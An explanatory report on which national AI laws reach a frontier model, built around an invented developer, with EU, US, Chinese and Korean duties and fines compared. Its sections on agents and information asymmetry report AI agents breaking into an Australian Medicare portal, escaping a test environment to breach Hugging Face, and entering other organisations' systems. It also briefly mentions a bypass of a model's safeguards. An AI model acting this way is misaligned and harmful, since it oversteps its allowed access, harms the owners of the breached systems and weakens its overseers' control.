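# AI across borders: which rules apply, how data laws diverge, what developers tell governments, and what safety cooperation has achieved

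## How one AI model comes under many countries' rules

A general-purpose AI model can be used for many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The laws that apply to such models are mostly national, or regional in the case of the European Union, but the models serve people nearly everywhere over the internet. A company that trains one therefore answers to several governments, including some in countries where it has no office or staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, tracks more than 2,000 AI policies in over 80 jurisdictions, according to White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*. Not all of these policies are laws, and those that are have "very substantial inconsistencies", as the lawyer Robert Dickens told Mulrenan (2026), in *Setting the standards for AI*, though Dickens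 also sees some core principles emerging.

Tarnwell is an invented example of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. All its offices and data centres are in the US state of Washington. It has an annual turnover of $30 billion and users in a hundred countries. Its model has an average of 40 million daily users in the European Union, 6 million in California, 3 million in South Korea and 1 million in China.

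Foreign law applies to Tarnwell's model through its training data, its release on a market, the conversations users send to Tarnwell's servers, and the actions its agents take on computers in other countries.

### The training data

Before training its model, Tarnwell runs programs that copy web pages in bulk, including some that belong to a newspaper in Toronto. The copying and the training both happen on machines in Washington. Canadian law might still matter, depending on two separate questions: whether a Canadian court may hear the newspaper's complaint, and whether the Canadian statute covers copying in another country.

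OpenAI has already faced the first question. When the Toronto Star and other publishers sued it in Ontario, OpenAI argued that it is not located in the province, does no business there, and did the alleged crawling and training elsewhere, according to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. The court took the case anyway. Belmore Law's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use* lists several links to Ontario that the court relied on, none of which requires an office there: the collection of data from Canadian websites and users, Canadian trademark registrations, advertising to Ontario customers, and the terms of use on the publishers' own sites, which the court treated as a contract made in the province. The ruling covers only some of the OpenAI companies, and, as Sookman (2025) points out, the court has not decided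 the second question, whether the claims fall within the territorial scope of Canada's copyright act.

A British case shows how much that second question can matter. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty withdrew the training claim during the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK (Tobitt 2025). Copyright is territorial, so a British claim needs an infringing act in the UK. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Getty has a separate suit in the United States, where most of the training happened. For Tarnwell, the two cases suggest that training at home may defeat a foreign copyright claim but will not necessarily prevent the lawsuit.

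### The release

Next, Tarnwell opens its service to customers in France, or a French company builds the model into its own product. Foreign law may be designed to apply in such cases. A law has extraterritorial scope if it covers companies established outside the country that made it. The EU AI Act has this scope because it covers providers in other countries if people use their systems' output within the Union, as Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence* sets out. With 40 million daily users there, Tarnwell is clearly covered. The Act's reach is less clear for an employer outside the EU that uses an AI model to screen EU-based job candidates. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, says such an employer may "arguably be in scope", but treats how far the EU can actually exercise jurisdiction over it as a further question. A regulator has more leverage over a company that earns money in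 its market.

White & Case observe that several AI laws may apply to one business at once, and that international companies may end up working to the strictest definition of AI among them. A US state's AI law may also apply to a system used in the EU if, for instance, the provider is headquartered in that state, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

Tarnwell's own government can also decide who abroad may use the model. In 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment while the directive was in force, noted that it effectively disabled both models for every customer.

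### The conversations

A receptionist at a clinic in Melbourne pastes a patient's letter into Tarnwell's chatbot and asks for a summary. The patient has never heard of Tarnwell. The letter goes to a server in Washington, where the model processes it and sends back the summary.

Australia's privacy regulator advised in October 2024 that privacy duties cover any personal information entered into an AI system, and any output that contains personal information. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia* summarises the advice. The regulator also recommended entering no personal information into publicly available tools. It addressed the guidance to organisations that use AI products, so the clinic has its own duties, whatever Tarnwell's may be. Other countries add conditions on sending the data abroad. Under EU law, for example, a company needs a transfer mechanism, which is a legal route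 for personal data to leave the EU.

Tarnwell can choose which countries it sells in, but it has much less control over whom its users write about. For example, a user in Seattle may paste in a letter from a patient in Seoul.

### The agents

An AI agent is a model that takes actions to carry out a task, such as opening websites or running code, without a person approving each step. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent instructed to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from one Australian health body, failed, and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level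 records.

This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. No Australian had bought or used it. Australia became involved only because the server was there, and the same could happen to Tarnwell in a country where it has never released anything.

Even in the United States, it is unsettled which law then applies to the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the main US computer-misuse statute when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Liability under such statutes usually depends on what a person intended, and no person had directly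 told the models to break into Hugging Face's systems. International law offers little help because it binds states. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, although states arguably have a duty to take care over what companies develop on their territory.

### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and interoperability

When countries' rules differ, a company has to pay to find out what each country requires, adapt its product, and prove to each authority that the product complies. The OECD describes these three costs for trade in general in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* Governments can lower them by several methods that people often confuse. An electric kettle can illustrate how the methods differ.

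Harmonisation means that different countries adopt the same rule. A manufacturer that sells kettles across the EU works to one set of safety requirements and puts one CE mark on the base. This reduces all three costs. Enforcement can still vary, because member states write EU directives into their own law, with some room for variation, and police them separately. The OECD also lists two drawbacks of harmonisation: the loss of national control and the risk that a joint rule fits local conditions badly.

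Mutual recognition means that two countries accept each other's tests or approvals as meeting their own rules. The EU and Japan concluded such an agreement in 2001, and it covers electrical products, according to a list kept by the OECD. An approved body in Japan can test a kettle against the European requirements, and the European side accepts the result without testing again. EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition agreements* describes this general procedure. Each side keeps its own rules, so the manufacturer still has to learn and meet both sets but avoids a second round of tests.

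Recognition can also go only one way. Great Britain has had its own mark, UKCA, since the UK left the EU, but it still accepts the EU requirements for ordinary electrical equipment, one of the categories listed in the British government's *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*. The EU does not accept the UKCA mark, according to BBF's *Brexit*, a notice for businesses.

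Interoperability, in the narrow sense, means that rules differ but a company can meet them with the same evidence or procedure. Britain's "Fast-Track UKCA" comes close to this. Under the government's *Product safety and metrology regulatory changes*, a manufacturer whose kettle meets recognised EU requirements may also put the British mark on it, so one file of test results supports both marks. Many people use the word more loosely. The OECD treats interoperability as the general aim of regulatory co-operation, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes mutual recognition and harmonisation in it. A government or company that calls for "interoperable" AI rules may therefore want interoperability in the narrow sense, mutual recognition or harmonisation.

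Under harmonisation, Korea and the EU would require the same test of Tarnwell's model for the same danger. Under mutual recognition, Korean officials would accept a European laboratory's finding that the model meets the Korean rule. Under interoperability, each side would keep its own rule and make its own decision, but Tarnwell would send both the same risk report.

Experience with ordinary goods suggests that mutual recognition will be hard to achieve for AI. The OECD finds that such agreements work only where rules diverge little and regulators trust each other's systems, and that they are costly to negotiate and maintain. Laboratories that test kettles also have settled methods for measuring heat and current, but methods for measuring AI are still underdeveloped. Standards tell you what good looks like, the OECD economist Luis Aranda said at a conference that White covered, "but they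 don't tell you how to measure good". Interoperability is the likelier near-term gain, because it is easier for governments to share a report than to share a verdict.

### Laws, codes and promises

The rules Tarnwell faces also differ in legal force. Binding law applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and a court or regulator can penalize the company for breaking it.

Some codes are optional, but following them helps a company show that it complies with a law. In product safety, the British government designates certain technical standards, and a manufacturer that follows them gets what STC (2026), a product-testing company, calls a statutory presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standards must still meet those requirements, but can prove it some other way. The EU's Code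 of Practice for general-purpose models works similarly, though without the statutory presumption. A company that signs it has a ready-made way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, and one that refuses still has those duties.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. The G7 governments' code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code, is one example. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*, an interview from February 2026, the lawyer Lee Tiedrich cites the EU and G7 codes as voluntary codes that some technology companies have implemented. Companies can choose whether to sign either one, but only the EU code is backed by statutory duties, which still apply if a company stops complying with the code. Tiedrich still sees a use for non-binding instruments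 because they can usually adapt faster than statutes.

An outsider cannot always tell from a company's documents which of these it is under. Nearly half the companies that cite the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it, according to research reported in Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026). If Tarnwell writes that it "aligns with" a law, it helps to ask whether that law applies to the company and which authority could act if the statement stopped being true.

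### What companies know and what governments can reach

Companies know things that regulators do not because the evidence arises on the companies' own machines. Tarnwell holds the training records, internal test results and logs of its agents' actions, while a ministry abroad sees only a finished product or some odd traffic on a server. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. Even with its own records, the company had taken almost two months to notice the breach. The European Commission also relied on companies for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It also reports that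 civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

No government can manage these risks alone, because none controls every place where a risk arises and causes harm. Australia could repair its own portal, but without help from OpenAI or the United States it could not search the company's records for similar cases or change how the company tests its agents. One question that the OECD proposes for officials deciding whether to co-operate applies here: do foreign parties hold critical elements of what the regulator needs? The United States is a partial exception, since several of the leading developers are based there and its order to Anthropic took effect for customers everywhere. But it has no such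 power over a developer in China, whose agents could enter an American server just as easily. Co-operation does not replace national authorities. As Just Security notes, no central body enforces international law, and holding anyone to account for harm abroad still depends on states and their domestic legal systems.

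## Working out which AI laws apply to a model

To find out which AI laws apply to its model, a developer needs to know where it offers the model, what legal role it has there, which thresholds it crosses, what it must file, and who can penalize it for not filing. The EU AI Act involves the most steps and has by far the largest fines, so it makes sense to start there.

Several thresholds depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose Tarnwell's newest model has 1 trillion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens. The estimate is then 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

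### Where the model is offered, and in what role

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A model is placed on the market when it first becomes available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service, inside someone else's app, or through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). If Tarnwell closed its own website to Europeans but let a French company build on the model through the API, Tarnwell would still be a provider.

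A model that Tarnwell never sold could still count, because the Commission includes models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

The French company, by contrast, provides an AI system, meaning a product built around a model, and depends on Tarnwell for information about the model inside. It becomes a model provider only if it modifies Tarnwell's model using more than a third of the compute originally used to train it. That third is 10²⁶ operations, far more than ordinary customisation takes. These readings come from guidelines that do not bind the courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them is relying on winning in court.

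Other laws define the roles differently. California's frontier law assigns duties based on who trained the model. Korea's covers both developers and businesses that put AI into their products, and it extends to acts abroad that affect Korean users. China's covers anyone who provides generative AI to the public in the mainland. If the French company sold its app in Seoul, it could have duties under Korean law but none under California's.

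### Which thresholds it crosses

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. The Act itself sets a second threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model is among the most capable and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Training Tarnwell's model took 30 times that many operations.

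A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not that capable, but the duties apply until the European Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria it lists include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can use.

California and Korea both set their compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall below them but still be subject to the EU's heaviest duties. California and Korea also set company-size thresholds, which the EU does not use for this purpose. California reserves most duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Korea uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies need a representative.

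The easiest mistake at this stage is notifying the Commission too late. A provider must notify it within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will meet it. A company usually knows that it will meet the threshold when it plans the training run, which may be months before release. If Tarnwell's lawyers don't hear about the model until the company starts marketing it for release, the notification will already be late.

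### What a provider must file in the EU

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. As the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, ready for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
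- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for rights holders who have opted out;
- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

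As a company outside the EU, Tarnwell also needs an authorised representative established in the Union. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule, which requires the company to appoint one in writing before the model goes on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that Tarnwell is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

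If a model is released openly, meaning that anyone may freely use, change and redistribute it and its parameters are public, the provider does not have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so they would not help Tarnwell. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

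An outsider can check only part of this. Providers must publish the training summary, so a missing one is easy to spot. They give the technical documentation to the authorities on request, and it is confidential, as is most of what they send about their risk assessments.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out what a provider must achieve but gives little detail on how. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice, which supplies that detail and has the approval of the Commission and the member states' AI Board. Providers can use the Code until European harmonised standards are available, which will carry a stronger presumption of conformity.

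The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers. The first has a form for technical documentation, and the second commits signatories to steps such as obeying machine-readable opt-outs when they copy web pages and giving rights holders somewhere to complain. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Each company writes a safety framework covering which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. It must always examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

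In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reported that Meta refused all three chapters, saying the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". The first list contained no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and none of the best-known Chinese developers had joined by September 2026.

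A company that doesn't sign the EU code of practice gives up legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to propose its own means of compliance and wait for the Commission to judge whether they are adequate. When the first list of signatories came out, Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The expectation about fines has some basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

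Refusing to sign the Code may give a provider less freedom than it seems to. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, says the Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

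The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, require access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, answering it misleadingly, or refusing access to the model. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

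According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, technical talks with providers are the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly, sending out documents headed "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler found the requests more complex than the heading suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, which covered safety, security and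 how they train their models.

In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, responded to the incidents with OpenAI's agents by reminding providers that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. In late November, according to Uuk, civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to ensure the requests led to evaluations, market removal and fines.

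The Commission may not have the staff for that. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company that received a request. Pour Demain, an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists some outside help for the Office, including a panel of 60 independent experts, a complaint form, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a provider's model. Such channels could help the Office learn of incidents sooner. After OpenAI's models broke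 into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The dates that moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delays the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses. It does not delay Tarnwell's duties as a model provider. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety rules.

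The legislators' reason, given in the opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, as 高 notes.

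If the French company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, it has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, but Tarnwell, which supplies the tool's model, has no such extension.

The Omnibus also made one rule stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers purpose-built "nudification" apps, and also general chatbots if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, which is higher than the maximum for breaching the duties on models. For Tarnwell, 7% would be $2.1 billion.

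### The United States

No US federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers, and the binding rules for frontier models come from the states. In September 2026 several developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick to self-regulation.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious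 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, about every three months. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Failing to follow its own framework is one ground for penalizing a developer. Tarnwell decides what to promise in its framework, but California can enforce those promises once Tarnwell publishes them.

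New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a version that differed considerably from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would closely align the two. The act now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and also requires a published framework. It gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

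A federal rule could displace both laws, which is known as pre-emption. The first major attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, put some states' broadband funding at risk, and called for a draft federal statute to override those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so Tarnwell has to treat SB 53 as binding unless Congress or a court sets it aside.

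Congress might also add duties. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

### China, Korea and Japan

China regulates the service more than the model. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, however much compute was used to train the model. A provider must pass a security assessment before launch if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that regulators read broadly enough to include general chatbots. The provider must also file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch.

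The assessment largely tests the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, the provider should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90% of the model's answers are acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that are discriminatory or infringe someone's rights, and those that undermine state power or "core socialist values".

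Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The fine for failing to file an algorithm is at most 100,000 yuan, but breaches can also fall under China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, some of which have much larger fines. Regulators can also have a foreign service blocked, which is more direct than a fine.

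Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label the product's output. For the most advanced systems, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, it must also identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the science ministry. A foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several thresholds, including total annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of 1 million daily users in Korea.

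A company can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a representative, or disobeying a corrective order. A poor risk assessment therefore leads to a fine only if the ministry orders the company to fix it and the company refuses. The government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 imposes no fines. It asks companies to co-operate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses, then give advice or guidance. Tarnwell has nothing to file under the act, although Japan's other laws, such as those on privacy, still apply.

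### Tarnwell under four laws

The table covers the case where Tarnwell offers its new model openly in all four places. Currency conversions use rates of 1,400 won and 7 yuan to the dollar.

| | What triggers the law | Main duties | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Model available in the EU; compute above 10²⁵ | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, representative; risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | Notify within two weeks of knowing the model will cross the threshold; representative before release | 3% of worldwide turnover: $900 million |
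| **California** | Compute above 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Transparency report by release; summaries about every three months | $1 million per violation |
| **Korea** | Effect on Korean users; compute of at least 10²⁶; over 1 million daily users | Notice to users, labels, risk management, representative | Notice before use; other duties in force since 22 January 2026 | 30 million won: about $21,000 |
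| **China** | Generative AI service for the public in the mainland | Security assessment, algorithm filing, labels | Assessment before launch; filing within ten working days after it | 100,000 yuan for not filing: about $14,000 |

The EU figure is 3% of Tarnwell's $30 billion turnover, or $900 million. The alternative of €15 million is larger only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. California would have to prove 900 violations, each penalized at the maximum rate, to reach the same sum. Under the Schatz-Warner bill, the penalty for a single violation would pass California's maximum on the fifth day but would take 3,600 days, almost ten years, to reach the EU's.

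These are maximum fines, and the Commission has to keep any actual fine proportionate to the breach. A $14,000 fine is trivial for a company of Tarnwell's size, but both China and the EU can also cut off its access to their markets, which would be a more serious loss.

### Which evidence can serve more than one government

The compute estimate is the easiest to reuse. Tarnwell can check one careful calculation against the compute thresholds in the EU, California, New York and Korea, as long as it includes fine-tuning.

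Test results are nearly as useful. Suppose Tarnwell measures how much its model would help an untrained person make a pathogen. The result belongs in the model report for the AI Office, the summary California requires Tarnwell to publish, and the risk assessment for the Korean ministry. The level of detail will differ, because SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, while the AI Office receives a fuller version in confidence. The versions must still be consistent, because both California and the EU can penalise false or misleading statements.

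A single safety framework can also cover the EU, California and New York if Tarnwell writes it to the widest definition of risk. The EU's Code, for instance, includes harmful manipulation. A framework written only for California could leave that out, because manipulation might never cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident.

Some labelling work can be reused across jurisdictions. The EU, Korea and China all want people to be able to recognise AI-generated content, and the EU and China both require machine-readable marks. The same software could add these marks for both, but China requires its own metadata fields.

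Other compliance work satisfies only one government. A representative in Dublin cannot act as the representative in Seoul. The 2,000 Chinese test questions barely cover pathogens, and a pathogen test doesn't show whether a chatbot's answers on Chinese politics will satisfy the regulator. The EU has its own template for the summary of training data, and California's AB 2013 requires a separate account.

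### A patchwork, or the same duties several times over?

Technology companies and the Trump administration complain that AI developers face a patchwork of laws. In its 2025 executive order, the administration says that having 50 different state regimes is hardest on start-ups. Supporters of the frontier laws answer that these laws largely require the same things: testing for dangerous capabilities, writing and following a safety policy, and reporting serious incidents. They add that responsible developers already do most of this.

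The table and the statutes favour the supporters' case for California and New York, because the thresholds match and a framework that satisfies one state should need little change for the other. The argument about start-ups is also weak here, since a company with revenue below $500 million escapes most of the duties. That argument is stronger in the EU, where the basic duties begin at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, and there is no minimum revenue.

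The duties partly overlap across countries. The EU row of the table lists eight. Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reporting have close counterparts in California's law, and Korea's law also requires risk assessment. Korea also requires a representative, but Tarnwell must appoint and pay a second one. The documentation duties overlap in places. The copyright policy and the training summary have no counterpart elsewhere in the table, and China's content assessment has none in the EU's list. The rules are therefore interoperable only in the narrow sense, and only for about half of the work. None of these governments accepts another's assessment of a model. SB 53 allows California to accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports, but that is recognition within one country.

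The complaint is also about a part of the problem that matters little to a company like Tarnwell. If Congress overrode the state frontier laws, the California row would go, along with New York's very similar law, but the EU, Korean and Chinese rows and the $900 million would stay the same. Pre-emption would matter more to companies that deal with other kinds of state AI law, such as those on hiring software or companion chatbots, where states have copied each other less. Even the frontier laws will overlap only as long as states keep using the same definitions. If a third state set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or defined catastrophe differently, the industry would have a stronger argument.

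## Deciding where to release a model, and in what version

Once Tarnwell knows which laws apply, it has to decide where to release its new model and whether to release the same version everywhere. It can build one version that meets the strictest rule, make regional versions, launch later in some countries, or not launch there at all. Suppose the model comes with an assistant that reads a user's screen and operates other apps, and that a week before launch Tarnwell's lawyers still can't say whether the assistant is legal in the EU.

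### The four options

One version for everyone is the simplest to run. Tarnwell tests it once, and a safety fix reaches every user on the same day. People in countries with no AI law also get the protections that the EU or California requires.

A single version also makes the model worse for users everywhere when one government objects. The US export-control order of June 2026 covered two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, after a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, wherever the programmer lives. A single version is unworkable when countries' rules conflict. If Tarnwell applied China's rules on acceptable answers worldwide,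 a student in Seattle would get censored answers about Chinese politics.

Regional versions avoid that. The company usually keeps the same underlying model and changes the filters, labels or features according to the user's location. Each version needs its own tests, and a regulator in Seoul learns little from tests of an American version with different safeguards. People can also use a VPN, a service that hides their location, to reach another region's version. If one version has weaker safeguards, people who want to misuse the model will look for it.

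A delay gives the lawyers time and means users elsewhere will find some of the faults first, but it can be expensive. If the EU brings in a fifth of Tarnwell's turnover, or $6 billion a year, holding back its whole service for four months would cost $2 billion in revenue, more than twice the maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's duties on models. Holding back only the assistant would cost far less because most subscribers would stay.

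A developer that doesn't launch its model in a country avoids most of the duties of operating there, although Tarnwell's agents could still break into a server in that country. People there may instead use a competitor's model, or an openly released one whose safeguards anyone can remove. Sometimes a government decides for the company, as several have by restricting the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

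### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that companies often follow the strictest rule in every market, and that this rule is often the EU's. Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets", in a passage quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*. That article distinguishes it from two other ways EU rules spread: the legal reach of the Act itself, and copying by other legislatures. Bradford argues that if five conditions hold, companies adopt the EU's rules worldwide because doing so is cheaper than the alternatives, without any foreign government having to act.

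The EU must be a market too large to abandon. It is for Tarnwell's service as a whole, since leaving would mean giving up $6 billion a year. But companies rarely have to choose between complying and leaving. Tarnwell can withhold the assistant in the EU and keep selling subscriptions there, so the size of the market puts much less pressure on it to comply over a single feature.

The EU must also have the capacity to write and enforce rules, a condition it meets only in part. The Commission has strong formal powers, up to recalling a model, but its evaluation unit is small and it has not yet shown that it can sustain a case against a large developer.

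The third condition, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, an article in the Network Law Review, is that the EU's requirements must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. This condition holds fairly well for California, whose duties on testing and incident reports resemble the EU's, but not for China, whose content rules cover different matters.

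Fourth, companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a scholarly article on the AI Act, describes this as the limited ability of producers to divert their activities from the regulating market. The AI Act meets this condition because its duties depend on where a model is sold, so Tarnwell could not avoid them by moving its offices or data centres. Copyright law is easier to escape because a company can train its model in another country, as Getty's case against Stability AI showed. The Act tries to close that gap by requiring every provider that sells in the EU to have a copyright policy, wherever the training took place.

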